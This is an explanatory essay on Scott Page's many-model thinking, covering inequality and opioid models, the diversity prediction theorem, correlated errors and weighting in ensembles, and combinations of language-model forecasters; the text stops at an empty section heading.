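# Many-model thinking: combining models and methods whose weaknesses differ

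## Scott Page's case for using many models

Many-model thinking is the practice of applying several simple models to one question, so that each can fill in what another leaves out or expose what it gets wrong. The name comes from Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan who studies complex systems, such as economies and cities, whose many parts keep adapting to one another. Page used it as the title of a conference paper, *Many Model Thinking* (2016). He made the full case in a 2018 book, *The Model Thinker*, and published a short version for managers in the *Harvard Business Review*. Statisticians, philosophers of science and epidemiologists had arrived at related ideas largely on their own.

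Page came to many-model thinking by changing fields. On The Inequality Podcast (2025), he recalls starting a doctorate in mathematics, switching to game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice), and then going to the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, in his teachers' place. At the time, game theorists mostly had results for two players or infinitely many. The Santa Fe researchers studied the cases in between, often by simulation, and Page has moved back and forth between equations and simulations ever since.

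The book has 29 chapters. The first three present the case for the approach, most of the others each cover a family of models (bell curves, networks, contagion, games), and the last applies several of them to the US opioid epidemic and to income inequality.

### Coherence at the price of coverage

A model is a simplified formal representation that people can reason with or fit to data. In a review of Page's book *The Model Thinker* that has the same title, Wendee quotes Page's description of models as "formal structures represented in mathematics and diagrams" and lists three kinds. Some models reduce a real thing to a few attributes. Others work by analogy and keep only the gist of a process. The rest are clearly artificial worlds that are useful for experiments.

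Schools teach students to use models one at a time. In *Many-Model Paradigm*, an extract from the book, Page describes students being told to apply Newton's first law, then the second, then the third. They are expected to identify the one proper model and apply it correctly. Page proposes trying several models on the same problem, though he admits that a ninth-grader who did so might have had to repeat the year. In international relations, for example, he would model the world both as a set of self-interested nations and as a shifting web of corporations and intergovernmental bodies.

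In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Page describes a trade-off in simple models. A model built on a few assumptions is logically coherent, and anyone can check what follows from them, but it leaves out many of the relevant parts of a complex problem. Several simple models can each be coherent and together cover more of the problem than any one of them does.

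To explain why people should use many models rather than build one bigger one, Page tells a story about two economists. One has spent twenty years on Keynesian models, which trace recessions mainly to shortfalls in spending, and the other has spent twenty years on real business cycle models, which trace them mainly to changes in productivity. They will not merge the two in a twenty-minute meeting, but they can keep both and give more weight to whichever fits the question. Page's co-author, the political philosopher Hélène Landemore, calls this outcome "positive dissensus". Page's argument is practical and doesn't show that large combined models are impossible, and economists do build them. A better argument for small models is that a person can still trace a surprising conclusion back to the assumption that produced it, which gets hard when there are hundreds of assumptions.

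A single market can require two models. Page points out on The Inequality Podcast that a student halfway through a course on time series could predict the world's total output of almost any commodity fairly well over a century. The commodity's price is harder to predict, and he mentions a very long paper on oil prices that, he jokes, is really about their unpredictability. The right model of the oil market therefore depends on which quantity someone wants to know.

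### Seven uses and three rules

Page lists seven uses of models under the acronym REDCAPE: reason, explain, design, communicate, act, predict and explore. Reasoning means working out what a set of assumptions implies, and explaining means accounting for something already observed. People also use models to design institutions and procedures, such as an auction or a voting rule, and to make particular choices, such as whether to vaccinate this month. Exploring means asking about situations that have never existed. Page's example of prediction is the SIR model of epidemics, which sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Infections rise slowly, then fast, then level off. With 40 days of case counts, health officials can now estimate a range for how many people will fall ill.

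Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, suggests in his review *Modeling the social* (2018) that the seven purposes of models come down to two: understanding a thing, and predicting or controlling it. Either way, the list matters because a model that serves one purpose may be useless for another. For example, a model of how fortunes compound over generations can explain why old money grows, but it doesn't help predict who will found the next great company.

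The *Harvard Business Review* article adds three rules for assembling an ensemble, a set of models or methods applied to the same question. The rules are to spread attention, boost predictions and seek conflict.

Spreading attention means choosing models that use different variables. Five models of inequality that are all based on education will all leave out the factors that education doesn't capture.

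Boosting is a machine learning method in which an analyst fits a model, fits a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong, and repeats the process. This is a good way to improve predictions, but some errors are due to chance, and a model fitted to them will do badly on new data. Also, because the first model's errors shaped the second, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

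Seeking conflict means adding a model whose implications contradict those of the models already in use. For example, if everyone hears a rumour from one broadcast, the number of new hearers is highest at the start and then falls. If people hear it from each other, the number starts low, climbs and then falls. An analyst who has only the second model might fit it to the data without considering the first, but one who has both knows to check whether the number of new hearers rose or fell in the first few days.

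### Three models of income inequality

*Diverse Teams*, Page's slides for a talk to the National Academies, lists eight models of inequality, grouped by discipline. In the simplest, which comes from physicists who study economies, people trade at random and a few end up very rich by chance alone. Four others concern technology that replaces low-skilled workers, neighbourhoods with bad schools that trap the poor, skills that parents pass on, and elites who favour their own through executive pay and university places for alumni's children. Page chooses the other three when he has only a few minutes, and he explains them in the interview with Knowledge at Wharton.

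The first is the economist Thomas Piketty's model of capital. When the return on wealth exceeds the economy's growth rate, people who own wealth get richer relative to people who don't. Page illustrates this with the rule of 72, which estimates the years a quantity takes to double by dividing 72 by its percentage growth rate. A fortune growing at 6% doubles every 12 years, so it grows 16-fold in 48 years. An economy growing at 3% doubles every 24 years, so it grows 4-fold in the same period. (Exact compounding gives 16.4 and 4.1.) The fortune therefore becomes four times as large relative to the economy.

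Page adds the condition that the rich don't spend too much. If owners save a fraction *s* of their 6% return, their fortune grows at 6% times *s*, which exceeds the economy's 3% growth only when *s* is above one half. If they save all of it, wealth quadruples in 24 years while the economy doubles, so a levy of half of each fortune every 24 years would hold the ratio of wealth to the economy steady. This is why Page connects the model with estate taxes.

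Page uses the superstar model to explain fortunes that compounding doesn't, such as those of Mark Zuckerberg and Beyoncé, who did not inherit theirs. Recording and broadcasting let everybody watch the best performer instead of the best one in town, and people copy each other's choices. Page cites the Music Lab experiment of Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, in which people chose songs to download. Downloads were spread fairly evenly when people could not see what others had downloaded, but a few songs got far more than the rest when they could. An estate tax does little about fortunes of this kind, at least until their owners die. In this model, the cause is how markets reward whoever comes first, and Page concedes that a remedy for that is difficult to find.

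The last of the three is assortative mating, the tendency of people to marry others like themselves. Suppose four people earn 20, 20, 100 and 100. If each low earner marries a high earner, both households have 120. If people marry those who earn the same as they do, one household has 40 and the other 200, even though nobody's pay has changed. Any remedy would be cultural, and Page suggests that in some well-paid couples one partner might decide to become an artist or a volunteer.

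Page says that this model has "enormous econometric power" in explaining how the distribution of income has changed, but a little algebra gives reason for caution. If both spouses' incomes have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of household income is 2σ²(1 + ρ). A rise in the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4, which would be a big social change, widens the standard deviation by about 8%. Page also mentions that more women now work. On the same assumptions, a move from one earner per household to two makes household incomes *more* equal relative to their average, unless the sorting is perfect. In reality, women's employment did not rise evenly across rich and poor couples, so only data can settle how much the sorting contributed. Still, a simple model allows this kind of check, unlike a verbal account of power couples.

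All three models can be true at once, and Page does not want to pick a winner among them. He thinks only the capital model lends itself naturally to a policy. That is fair, but a finance minister with one bill to pass needs to know whether capital accounts for most of the rise in inequality or a tenth of it. Even a complete list of mechanisms doesn't include that share, so someone has to measure it.

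### The opioid example

The simplest model of a painkiller is the one used in a clinical trial. Researchers give the drug to one group and not to another, and write each patient's outcome as *y* = α + β*T*, where *T* is 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the rest. The estimate of β is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. For opioids, Page says, the evidence showed that patients had less pain and went back to work sooner. A regulator using only this model would approve the drug.

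Page sets a Markov chain beside it. The course chapter *State transitions* defines a Markov chain as a system that moves among a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Page's chain has three states: in pain, free of pain, and addicted. A prescription moves people from pain to relief, but moves a few into addiction instead. Page says that if the chance of addiction rises from 1% to 3%, the share of people who are addicted can go from, for example, 2% to 8%.

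It is worth working the chain through to see whether this follows. In each period, let *a* be the chance that a pain-free person falls into pain, and *e* the chance that a person in pain leaves that state. Of that *e*, let *q* be the part that leads to addiction, with the rest leading to relief. Let *c* be the chance that an addicted person recovers and joins the pain-free. In the long run the shares *P* (pain), *N* (no pain) and *A* (addicted) settle down, which means that as many people enter each state as leave it:

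- for pain, *aN* = *eP*
- for addiction, *qP* = *cA*

By the first equation, people in pain make up a fixed fraction *a*/(*a* + *e*) of everyone who isn't addicted. Call that fraction *p*. Since the three shares add up to 1, the second equation becomes

*A* / (1 − *A*) = *pq* / *c*

The left-hand side is the odds of addiction, and *q* appears on the right only as a multiplier, so tripling *q* triples the odds. A share of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, and tripling those odds gives 6 to 98, or a share of 5.8%. The basic chain therefore raises the share from 2% to about 6% and does not by itself produce Page's 8%.

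In the table, *a* is 20% and *e* is 80%, so a fifth of the people who aren't addicted are in pain.

| Chance of addiction (*q*) | Chance of recovery (*c*) | In pain | No pain | Addicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 19.6% | 78.4% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 10% | 18.9% | 75.5% | 5.7% |
| 3% | 6.9% | 18.4% | 73.6% | 8.0% |

The chain could reach 8% if recovery also became harder, with the chance per period falling from 10% to about 7%. It could also get there if more people entered the pain state and received the drug, 29% of the non-addicted instead of 20%, or if the chance of addiction rose to 4.3% instead of 3%. Sending people who recover back to the pain state only raises the 5.7% to 5.8%. Taking literally Page's remark that people who enter the addicted state can't get out doesn't produce 8% either. With no recovery, everybody ends up addicted in the long run whatever the value of *q*, so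 the sensible question is how fast. In the time a low rate would take to addict 2% of people, a tripled rate would addict 5.9%.

People who are already addicted might also make others more likely to become addicted. Little's review mentions the clustering of opioid users as one factor in the epidemic. With this feedback, the response could easily be more than proportional, but the probabilities would no longer be fixed, so the model would not be a plain Markov chain.

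Page was speaking on the radio and introduced the 8% with "say", so the exact number doesn't matter much. His practical point still holds after the correction, but for a slightly different reason, which is that addiction lasts. In the first row of the table, only 0.2% of the population becomes addicted in any one period, but 2% are addicted at any one time because each case lasts ten periods on average. A regulator who looks only at new cases during a short trial sees a small part of the eventual problem.

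Page believes that regulators would have limited prescriptions to five days from the beginning if they had used the chain more seriously. That is harder to accept as stated, because by his own account the people who approved the drugs did estimate the chance of addiction. But they estimated it from patients who took small amounts, because nobody wanted to create addicts in a trial, and doctors then prescribed a month's supply. An analyst who feeds the trial's 1% into the chain gets a reassuring 2%. The second model helps only if someone also asks what would happen if the 1% were wrong, and the reason to suspect that it was comes from knowing how the trial worked.

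Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky (2025), in *The Downward Spiral*, show what it takes to turn a sketch like Page's into an empirical model. They use US data to estimate the chances of moving into and out of addiction and of dying from an overdose. In their model, people choose whether to use opioids recreationally, knowing the risks, and the risks depend on how much they use. They also treat 2000–2010 and 2010–2019 as separate periods. Their single elaborate model covers much of what Page's two simple ones leave out, including the deaths of more than 700,000 people from opioid overdoses since 2000.

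### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers liked the book's range. Ted G. Lewis (2019), in *The Model Thinker by Scott E. Page*, calls it an encyclopedia of important models and treats it as a reference work. Wendee finds the argument for many models convincing, but warns that many readers may finish the book a little frustrated, because the material is difficult even with most of the mathematics taken out.

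Lewis also makes the most complaints. The book needed an editor and has no index. The chapter on networks is somewhat dated and omits newer measures of how easily something spreads through an irregularly shaped network. Lewis thinks the opening chapters spend far too long on a goal that nobody should dispute. They also define information as data sorted into categories, which differs from the standard meaning in information theory, a measure of uncertainty, that Page introduces only in chapter 12. Lewis's most substantial complaint is that the book sticks to mathematics and neglects algorithms. That gap is odd, because Page told Knowledge at Wharton that machine learning already combines many models, through ensembles of small algorithms and rules.

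None of the three reviewers disputes the central claim, and Little offers a philosophical argument for it: social processes nearly always have several kinds of cause working at different speeds, so social theorists should expect to need several kinds of model. This seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than some made for the book. A notice of *The Model Thinker* reprints the description of Page's online course, which includes the claim that people who think with lots of models outperform people who use only one, without citing a study. Even if the pattern is real, people who know many models have probably had more training, so a comparison of the two groups would also reflect the effects of that training.

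Steven Durlauf, the economist who hosts The Inequality Podcast, raised a more pointed objection. He said that conventional economic models have precise methods for connecting theory to data, which models of complex systems mostly lack. Page called this "more than fair". He added that calling something complex almost implies that it will be hard to predict, which makes such a model hard to test. It is easy to add a model to an ensemble, but if nobody can check it against data, nobody can tell whether it covers something the other models miss or only offers a plausible story.

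### Five ways a second model can help

Page tends to move between several arguments without saying when he does so. The opioid example shows one model supplying what another omits. Wendee quotes a general claim from the book, that a varied collection of models is more accurate than its average member. This claim is about numerical error and would hold even if all the models used the same variables. Distinguishing the arguments requires a few more terms. A *method* is any procedure that produces an answer from evidence: a model, a study design, a statistical technique or a test. A *bias* is an error that pushes a method's answers in one direction and does not shrink with more data. An *artefact* is a result that comes from the method and not from the thing under study.

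The simplest benefit of using many models is coverage, which means that one model includes a factor another leaves out. For example, the Markov chain includes a state for addiction, which the trial comparison lacks. The two address different questions, so neither can be used to correct errors in the other. Coverage helps only if the missing factor matters and the second model gets it roughly right.

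Averaging two estimates cancels some of their error when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose that 1,000 people in a county are addicted, and that a survey gives an estimate of 800 while pharmacy records give 1,300. The average, 1,050, is closer than either. If the estimates had been 1,200 and 1,300, the average would have been 1,250, and anyone who knew which method was better would have been more accurate using it alone. The diversity prediction theorem, a piece of algebra that Page relies on heavily, gives the exact gain from averaging.

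When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether to approve a drug, two methods that disagree can't settle it. With three or more methods, a majority vote can correct one method's error, provided that the methods are usually right and tend to fail on different cases. The jury theorem makes this precise. The Hong–Page theorem, which Page proved with the economist Lu Hong, is a related result about groups of problem-solvers.

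Agreement between methods can also confirm a result, because methods with unrelated weaknesses would all be wrong in the same way only by coincidence. In his 2016 paper, Page describes this with a phrase from the biologist Richard Levins, who called truth "the intersection of independent lies". The methods have to be independent, so if a Markov chain takes its probabilities from a trial that found little addiction, its agreement with the trial doesn't confirm the finding.

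Disagreement is also useful because it can expose an artefact. Trials with short courses of opioids found a low rate of addiction. Suppose that researchers then followed patients on a month's supply and found 3% instead of 1%. The low figure would be partly due to the length of the trials, and adding more patients on the same short course would not have removed that bias. Averaging worked for the survey and the pharmacy records, but here it would give 2%, which is wrong both for patients on a few days' pills and for patients on a month's supply.

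## Averaging and weighting numerical predictions

The simplest way to combine several numerical predictions is to take their mean, as in the survey and pharmacy records example. The diversity prediction theorem shows where the gain from averaging comes from, and further algebra shows how quickly that gain shrinks when predictions share their errors.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose that *n* models predict a quantity whose true value is θ. Let *s*ᵢ be the prediction of model *i*, and *c* the mean of all the predictions. *Prediction diversity* is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from *c*. The theorem is:

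(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

In words, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their prediction diversity.

To prove it, split each model's error into the distance from its prediction to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

*s*ᵢ − θ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ)

Squaring both sides gives:

(*s*ᵢ − θ)² = (*s*ᵢ − *c*)² + 2(*s*ᵢ − *c*)(*c* − θ) + (*c* − θ)²

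Averaging over all the models removes the middle term, because differences from a mean add up to zero, and leaves the last term unchanged, because it is the same for every model. The average squared error is therefore the diversity plus the squared error of the mean, which is the theorem rearranged.

The table works through two sets of predictions of a quantity whose true value is 110.

| Predictions | Mean | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the best member |
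|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 125 | 105 | 241.7 | 216.7 | 25 | 100 |
| 90, 100, 105 | 98.3 | 175 | 38.9 | 136.1 | 25 |

When the predictions are 90, 100 and 125, their mean is closer to the truth than any of them. Predictions of 90, 100 and 105 are more accurate on average, but all of them are too low, so their mean is also too low and is less accurate than the prediction of 105. Because diversity can't be negative, the theorem guarantees that the mean is at least as good as the average member, but not that it is better than the best one.

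In the county example, where the true number was 1,000, both pairs of estimates have an average squared error of 65,000. The pair 800 and 1,300 has a diversity of 62,500, so its mean is off by 50 people. The pair 1,200 and 1,300 has a diversity of 2,500, so its mean is off by 250.

### Why more diversity is not always better

In his slides *Leveraging Diversity*, Page applies the theorem to a 1906 country fair contest in which about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton later analysed the guesses. In Page's figures, the crowd's squared error was 0.6, the average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4. A typical guess was therefore about 54 pounds off, while the mean guess was off by less than a pound.

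The high diversity of the guesses does not explain why the crowd did well. If every guess had been twice as far from the crowd's mean, on the same side of it, diversity would have quadrupled to 11,821.6 and the average squared error would have risen to 11,822.2, but the mean would have been exactly as accurate.

As an identity, the theorem holds for any set of numbers. Changing one prediction usually changes both terms on the right, so raising diversity can also change the average error. If the prediction of 125 in the table were 155 instead, diversity would rise from 216.7 to 816.7, but the mean would go from 5 too low to 5 too high. If it were 170, diversity would rise to 1,266.7 and the mean would be 10 too high. A new prediction helps when it moves the mean towards the truth, and nobody knows in advance which direction that is.

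In machine learning, the same identity is called the ambiguity decomposition, after a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although it applies only to squared error and the ordinary mean. They also object to the many methods that try to maximise diversity, and recommend balancing diversity against the members' own accuracy. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) gives the algebraic reason, which is that the variance of the individual models enters both the average error and the diversity, so it is hard to raise one without changing the other.

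### How shared errors limit an average

The theorem describes a single question whose answer is already known. To choose an ensemble beforehand, an analyst needs to know its expected error over many questions, which depends on how correlated its members' errors are.

Suppose that each of *n* predictions is unbiased, so that its errors average zero, and that the errors have variance σ². Suppose also that every pair of predictions has the same *error correlation*, *r*, meaning the degree to which they go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Taking the mean divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*²:

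variance of the mean's error = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n*

As *n* grows, the term divided by *n* shrinks towards zero, but *r*σ² stays the same, so adding predictions with the same correlation cannot bring the total below *r*σ².

The *effective number* is how many independent predictions would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. The mean of *m* independent predictions has variance σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *m* gives:

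effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

However large *n* becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Error correlation | 3 predictions | 10 predictions | 100 predictions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

If prediction errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging a hundred predictions reduces error little more than averaging three independent ones. An analyst who has ten of these correlated predictions would gain more by adding one with unrelated errors than by adding ninety more of the same kind.

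All this assumes that the predictions are unbiased. Page's more general formula adds *B*² to the expected squared error of the mean, where *B* is the models' average bias. If one model tends to be 10 too high and another 10 too low, *B* is zero. If every model tends to be 10 too high, the mean does too, whatever *n* is, which adds 100 to its expected squared error.

The spread of the predictions doesn't reveal a bias they share, because measuring each prediction's distance from the mean removes everything they have in common. Under the same assumptions, the expected diversity is (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *r*)σ², which doesn't contain the bias. Models that agree closely may therefore be accurate or may share the same error, a familiar problem with climate ensembles.

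Averaging can make a shared bias more conspicuous. *Wisdom from Diversity*, a study of how language models respond to headlines chosen to elicit bias, reports that simple averaging across models can make existing biases worse because the models are not varied enough. The mean's bias can't be larger than the members' average bias, but averaging removes noise that partly hid that bias. Suppose 25 models share an upward bias half as large as the standard deviation of each model's errors, and the errors follow a bell curve and are otherwise independent. Each model is too high on 69% of cases, while their mean is too high on 99%. The study got better results from locally weighted averages, which can give a model more weight on some kinds of case than on others.

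### The best weights for two predictors

An analyst who knows that one predictor is more accurate than another can give it more weight. Suppose that both are unbiased, that their error spreads (the standard deviations of their errors) are σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₁ the smaller, and that their errors have correlation *r*. If the better predictor gets weight *w* and the worse one gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is:

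*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*σ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight for the better predictor:

*w* = (σ₂² − *r*σ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

The worse predictor gets the rest, which is (σ₁² − *r*σ₁σ₂) divided by the same denominator. That is positive when σ₁ is greater than *r*σ₂, or in other words when:

*r* < σ₁/σ₂

The less accurate of two predictors should get some weight as long as the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger.

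For example, two predictors might have error spreads of 1 and 1.5 and an error correlation of 0.3. The ratio of the spreads is 0.67, well above the correlation, so the worse predictor should get some weight. The best weights are 0.23 for the worse predictor and 0.77 for the better one, which give an error variance of 0.87, compared with 1 for the better predictor alone. Equal weights give 1.04, which is slightly worse than using only the better predictor. With the same correlation, equal weights would beat the better predictor if the worse one's spread were below about 1.46.

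If the correlation is above the ratio, the formula gives the worse predictor a negative weight. With the same spreads and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 1.24 and −0.24. The negative weight helps because, when both predictors err in the same direction, the worse one usually errs by more. The gap between them therefore indicates the error they share, and the negative weight subtracts some of it. The variance falls to 0.95, but this gain is small and depends on knowing the correlation accurately, so few analysts would rely on it.

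The formulas also show when adding a weaker predictor helps more than adding a stronger one. Suppose an analyst has a predictor with a spread of 1 and can add one more. Adding an equally accurate predictor whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's lowers the variance from 1 to 0.95. Adding one with a spread of 1.5 and uncorrelated errors lowers it to 0.81 with equal weights and to 0.69 with the best weights. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with language models, reports as a practical finding that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

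### Why equal weights often win

Forecasters often find that a plain average does as well as a carefully weighted one, or better. The best weights depend on how widely each model's errors spread and how strongly those errors correlate. Analysts have to estimate both from past cases, and the estimates are uncertain.

If an analyst estimates the weight by regression from *N* past cases, the expected error variance rises by about *V*/*N*, where *V* is the error variance under the ideal weights. Let *D* be the variance of the difference between the two predictions. A weight that misses the ideal by some amount raises the error variance by *D* times the square of that amount. The estimated weight has a variance of about *V*/(*DN*), and multiplying this by *D* gives *V*/*N*.

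With spreads of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3, equal weights raise the variance by 0.17 above the ideal. Estimated weights raise it by about 0.87/*N*, where *N* is the number of past cases, so they do better after fewer than ten cases. If the spreads are instead 1 and 1.1, the ideal variance is 0.710 and equal weights give 0.718, so estimated weights need about 100 past cases to do better. An ensemble of ten members has nine weights to estimate, which makes the increase from estimation about nine times as large. Estimating weights also assumes that the future resembles the past, which is doubtful for language models that companies replace every few months.

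Equal weights work well when the members are about equally accurate or the track record is short, but poorly when some members are much worse than others. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes similar findings by Mannes and colleagues about human experts. Seeking out a single expert helps only when expertise varies a lot within the crowd. Otherwise, a small crowd of people with a minimum level of expertise can be especially effective. Choosing such a crowd requires only a rough ranking of the forecasters, which takes much less data than estimating a full set of weights.

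### Boosting and stacking

Boosting and stacking are automatic ways to choose the members and weights of an ensemble. Boosting chooses both together, training each new model to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. With squared error, the procedure fits a simple model to the data, subtracts its predictions from the true values, and fits the next model to the remainder. It then adds a small fraction of the new model's prediction to the running total and repeats. The analyst stops adding models when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

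The members of a boosted ensemble are corrections, so it makes no sense to average them or to use the tenth one alone. Unlike averaging, boosting can fix a systematic mistake that every simple model makes, because the mistake remains in the leftover errors, where a later model can learn to correct it. This works only if the mistake is visible in the training data, because when the data are biased, each new model learns the same bias.

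Wood and colleagues contrast boosting, which deliberately creates differences between models, with methods that build the models in parallel. One parallel method, bagging, trains each model on a different random sample of the data, so the models differ by chance. Parallel methods mostly use equal weights, because there is no particular reason to expect one model to be better than another.

Stacking combines models that already exist. An analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains every model on nine, and records its predictions for the tenth. Repeating this for each part gives every model's prediction for every case, made without training on that case. The analyst then regresses the true values on these predictions and uses the coefficients as weights. With two unbiased models, this is the formula for *w* with estimates in place of the true spreads and correlation. The predictions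 must be for unseen cases, because a model that had memorised its training data would predict that data perfectly and receive all the weight. Analysts often also require the weights to be positive, which loses the small gains from negative weights but makes the estimates more stable.

The Netflix Prize, the best-known test of blending many models, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve Netflix's film recommendations by 10%. Page reports that BellKor, a competing team, began with 107 models. The best of them improved on Netflix's system by 6.8%, and a combination of them by 8.4%. By the end of the contest, the best single model had reached 8.4% and the winning ensemble 10.1%.

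These percentages are of the root mean squared error. In terms of squared error, combining the 107 models removed only about 3.4% of the best model's error. This suggests that the models shared most of their error. They must have shared some of it, since nobody can fully predict how many stars a person will give a film on a particular evening. The end of the contest fits this explanation. A rival group called The Ensemble merged the work of 23 teams and finished with an error of 0.856714, compared with 0.856704 for the winners. The rules rounded both to four decimal places, so they tied, and the winners took the prize because they had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

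### Averaging probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities. The diversity prediction theorem applies to them unchanged if they are scored by squared error, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

Many contests instead use a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Wood and colleagues prove that an exact version of the theorem still holds for this score, but only if the forecasts are combined by a geometric mean. This involves multiplying the *n* probabilities of each outcome, taking the *n*th root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The ordinary mean still does at least as well as the average member, but the size of the gain depends on which outcome occurs as well as on how much the forecasters disagree.

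Averaged probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. The mean of their forecasts is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or 84%. According to *Forecasting*, a crowd's average probability generally becomes more underconfident as the crowd becomes more diverse. Forecasters can correct for this by moving the average away from 50%, but the right correction is smaller when more of their evidence overlaps, and in this example it would be zero if both had read the same article.

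### Error correlation among language models

Language models make it easy to collect dozens of forecasts on a question, so the correlation between their errors now matters in practice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models that were already a generation or more old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test used 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that had been resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw a question's title and background and returned one probability. The correlations between pairs of models' errors, measured as probability minus outcome, were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77.

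Some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence. The mean correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78, almost unchanged.

Spiro concludes that the effective number is about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.18 for three models with a correlation of 0.77. The limit for infinitely many such models is 1.3. Either way, the mean of the three is only slightly more informative than a single forecast.

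But the correlation overstates how alike the models' mistakes are. If two forecasters both give coin tosses about a 50% chance of heads, their errors against the actual results will be almost perfectly correlated, even though neither has made a real mistake. Spiro's data allow a rough correction. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, so at most that much of the error was unforeseeable. The three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Subtracting 0.084 from the variances and covariances of their errors leaves an average correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between their avoidable errors is therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.77, which is still high. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is fair only if those figures were measured in the same way.

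All three models also leaned towards "yes". On average, their probabilities were too high by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. The reported scores, biases and correlations are enough to work out how the mean of the three would have done:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the three models' own scores | 0.175 |
| Claude, the best of the three | 0.161 |
| Mean of the three forecasts | 0.150 |
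| The same mean with its average bias removed | 0.138 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 |

Averaging beats the best model here by only about 7%. Removing the models' shared bias, which averaging does not reduce, would improve the score by about as much again. A forecaster would have to estimate that bias from earlier questions, but estimating one number is much easier than estimating a set of weights.

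If people copy the models' answers, human forecasts will become less useful as an independent source. Spiro looked for signs of copying in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no significant effect remained after allowing for movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro observed.

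### Which five forecasts to combine

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more practical question of which models to use when a forecaster can get only five forecasts per question. The researchers work at Mantic, a company that enters its own system in forecasting tournaments. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b they had trained on forecasting questions. The test set was 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Each model received research gathered in advance and made three forecasts per question.

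The researchers scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. They then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Removing one model at a time and finding the best team without it shows how much each member mattered. The best team was about 1.7 points worse without Grok 4, although Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, and about 0.6 points worse without the specially trained model. Removing just GPT-5 or just Gemini 3 Pro made the best team less than 0.1 points worse, because those two make such similar predictions that one can replace the other.

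The formulas for correlated errors predict this result, but the numbers are fragile. If an unlikely event happened that Grok 4 had put at 20% and the other four forecasts at 5%, including Grok 4 would raise the mean from 5% to 8%. That would add 68 points to the score on that question and 0.6 points to the average over all 113. Three such surprises would produce the entire 1.7 points. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and they treat the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the differences. But they chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so even the ranking needs to be confirmed on new ones.

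Results from the 101 teams also can't show that mixing models beats taking every forecast from the best one, because no team could include more than three forecasts from any one model. The evidence for mixing comes from a separate test that continuously varied the weights on three models. Blending GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while moving weight to the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. The best blend gave that model 56% of the weight, Gemini 3 Pro 26% and GPT-5 18%.

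Giving models different evidence, like choosing different models, can make their forecasts less alike, because models that read the same research share its gaps. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes work in which giving each model its own portion of the evidence reduced herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same material. It also mentions a study in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

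### Teams of bots and professional forecasters

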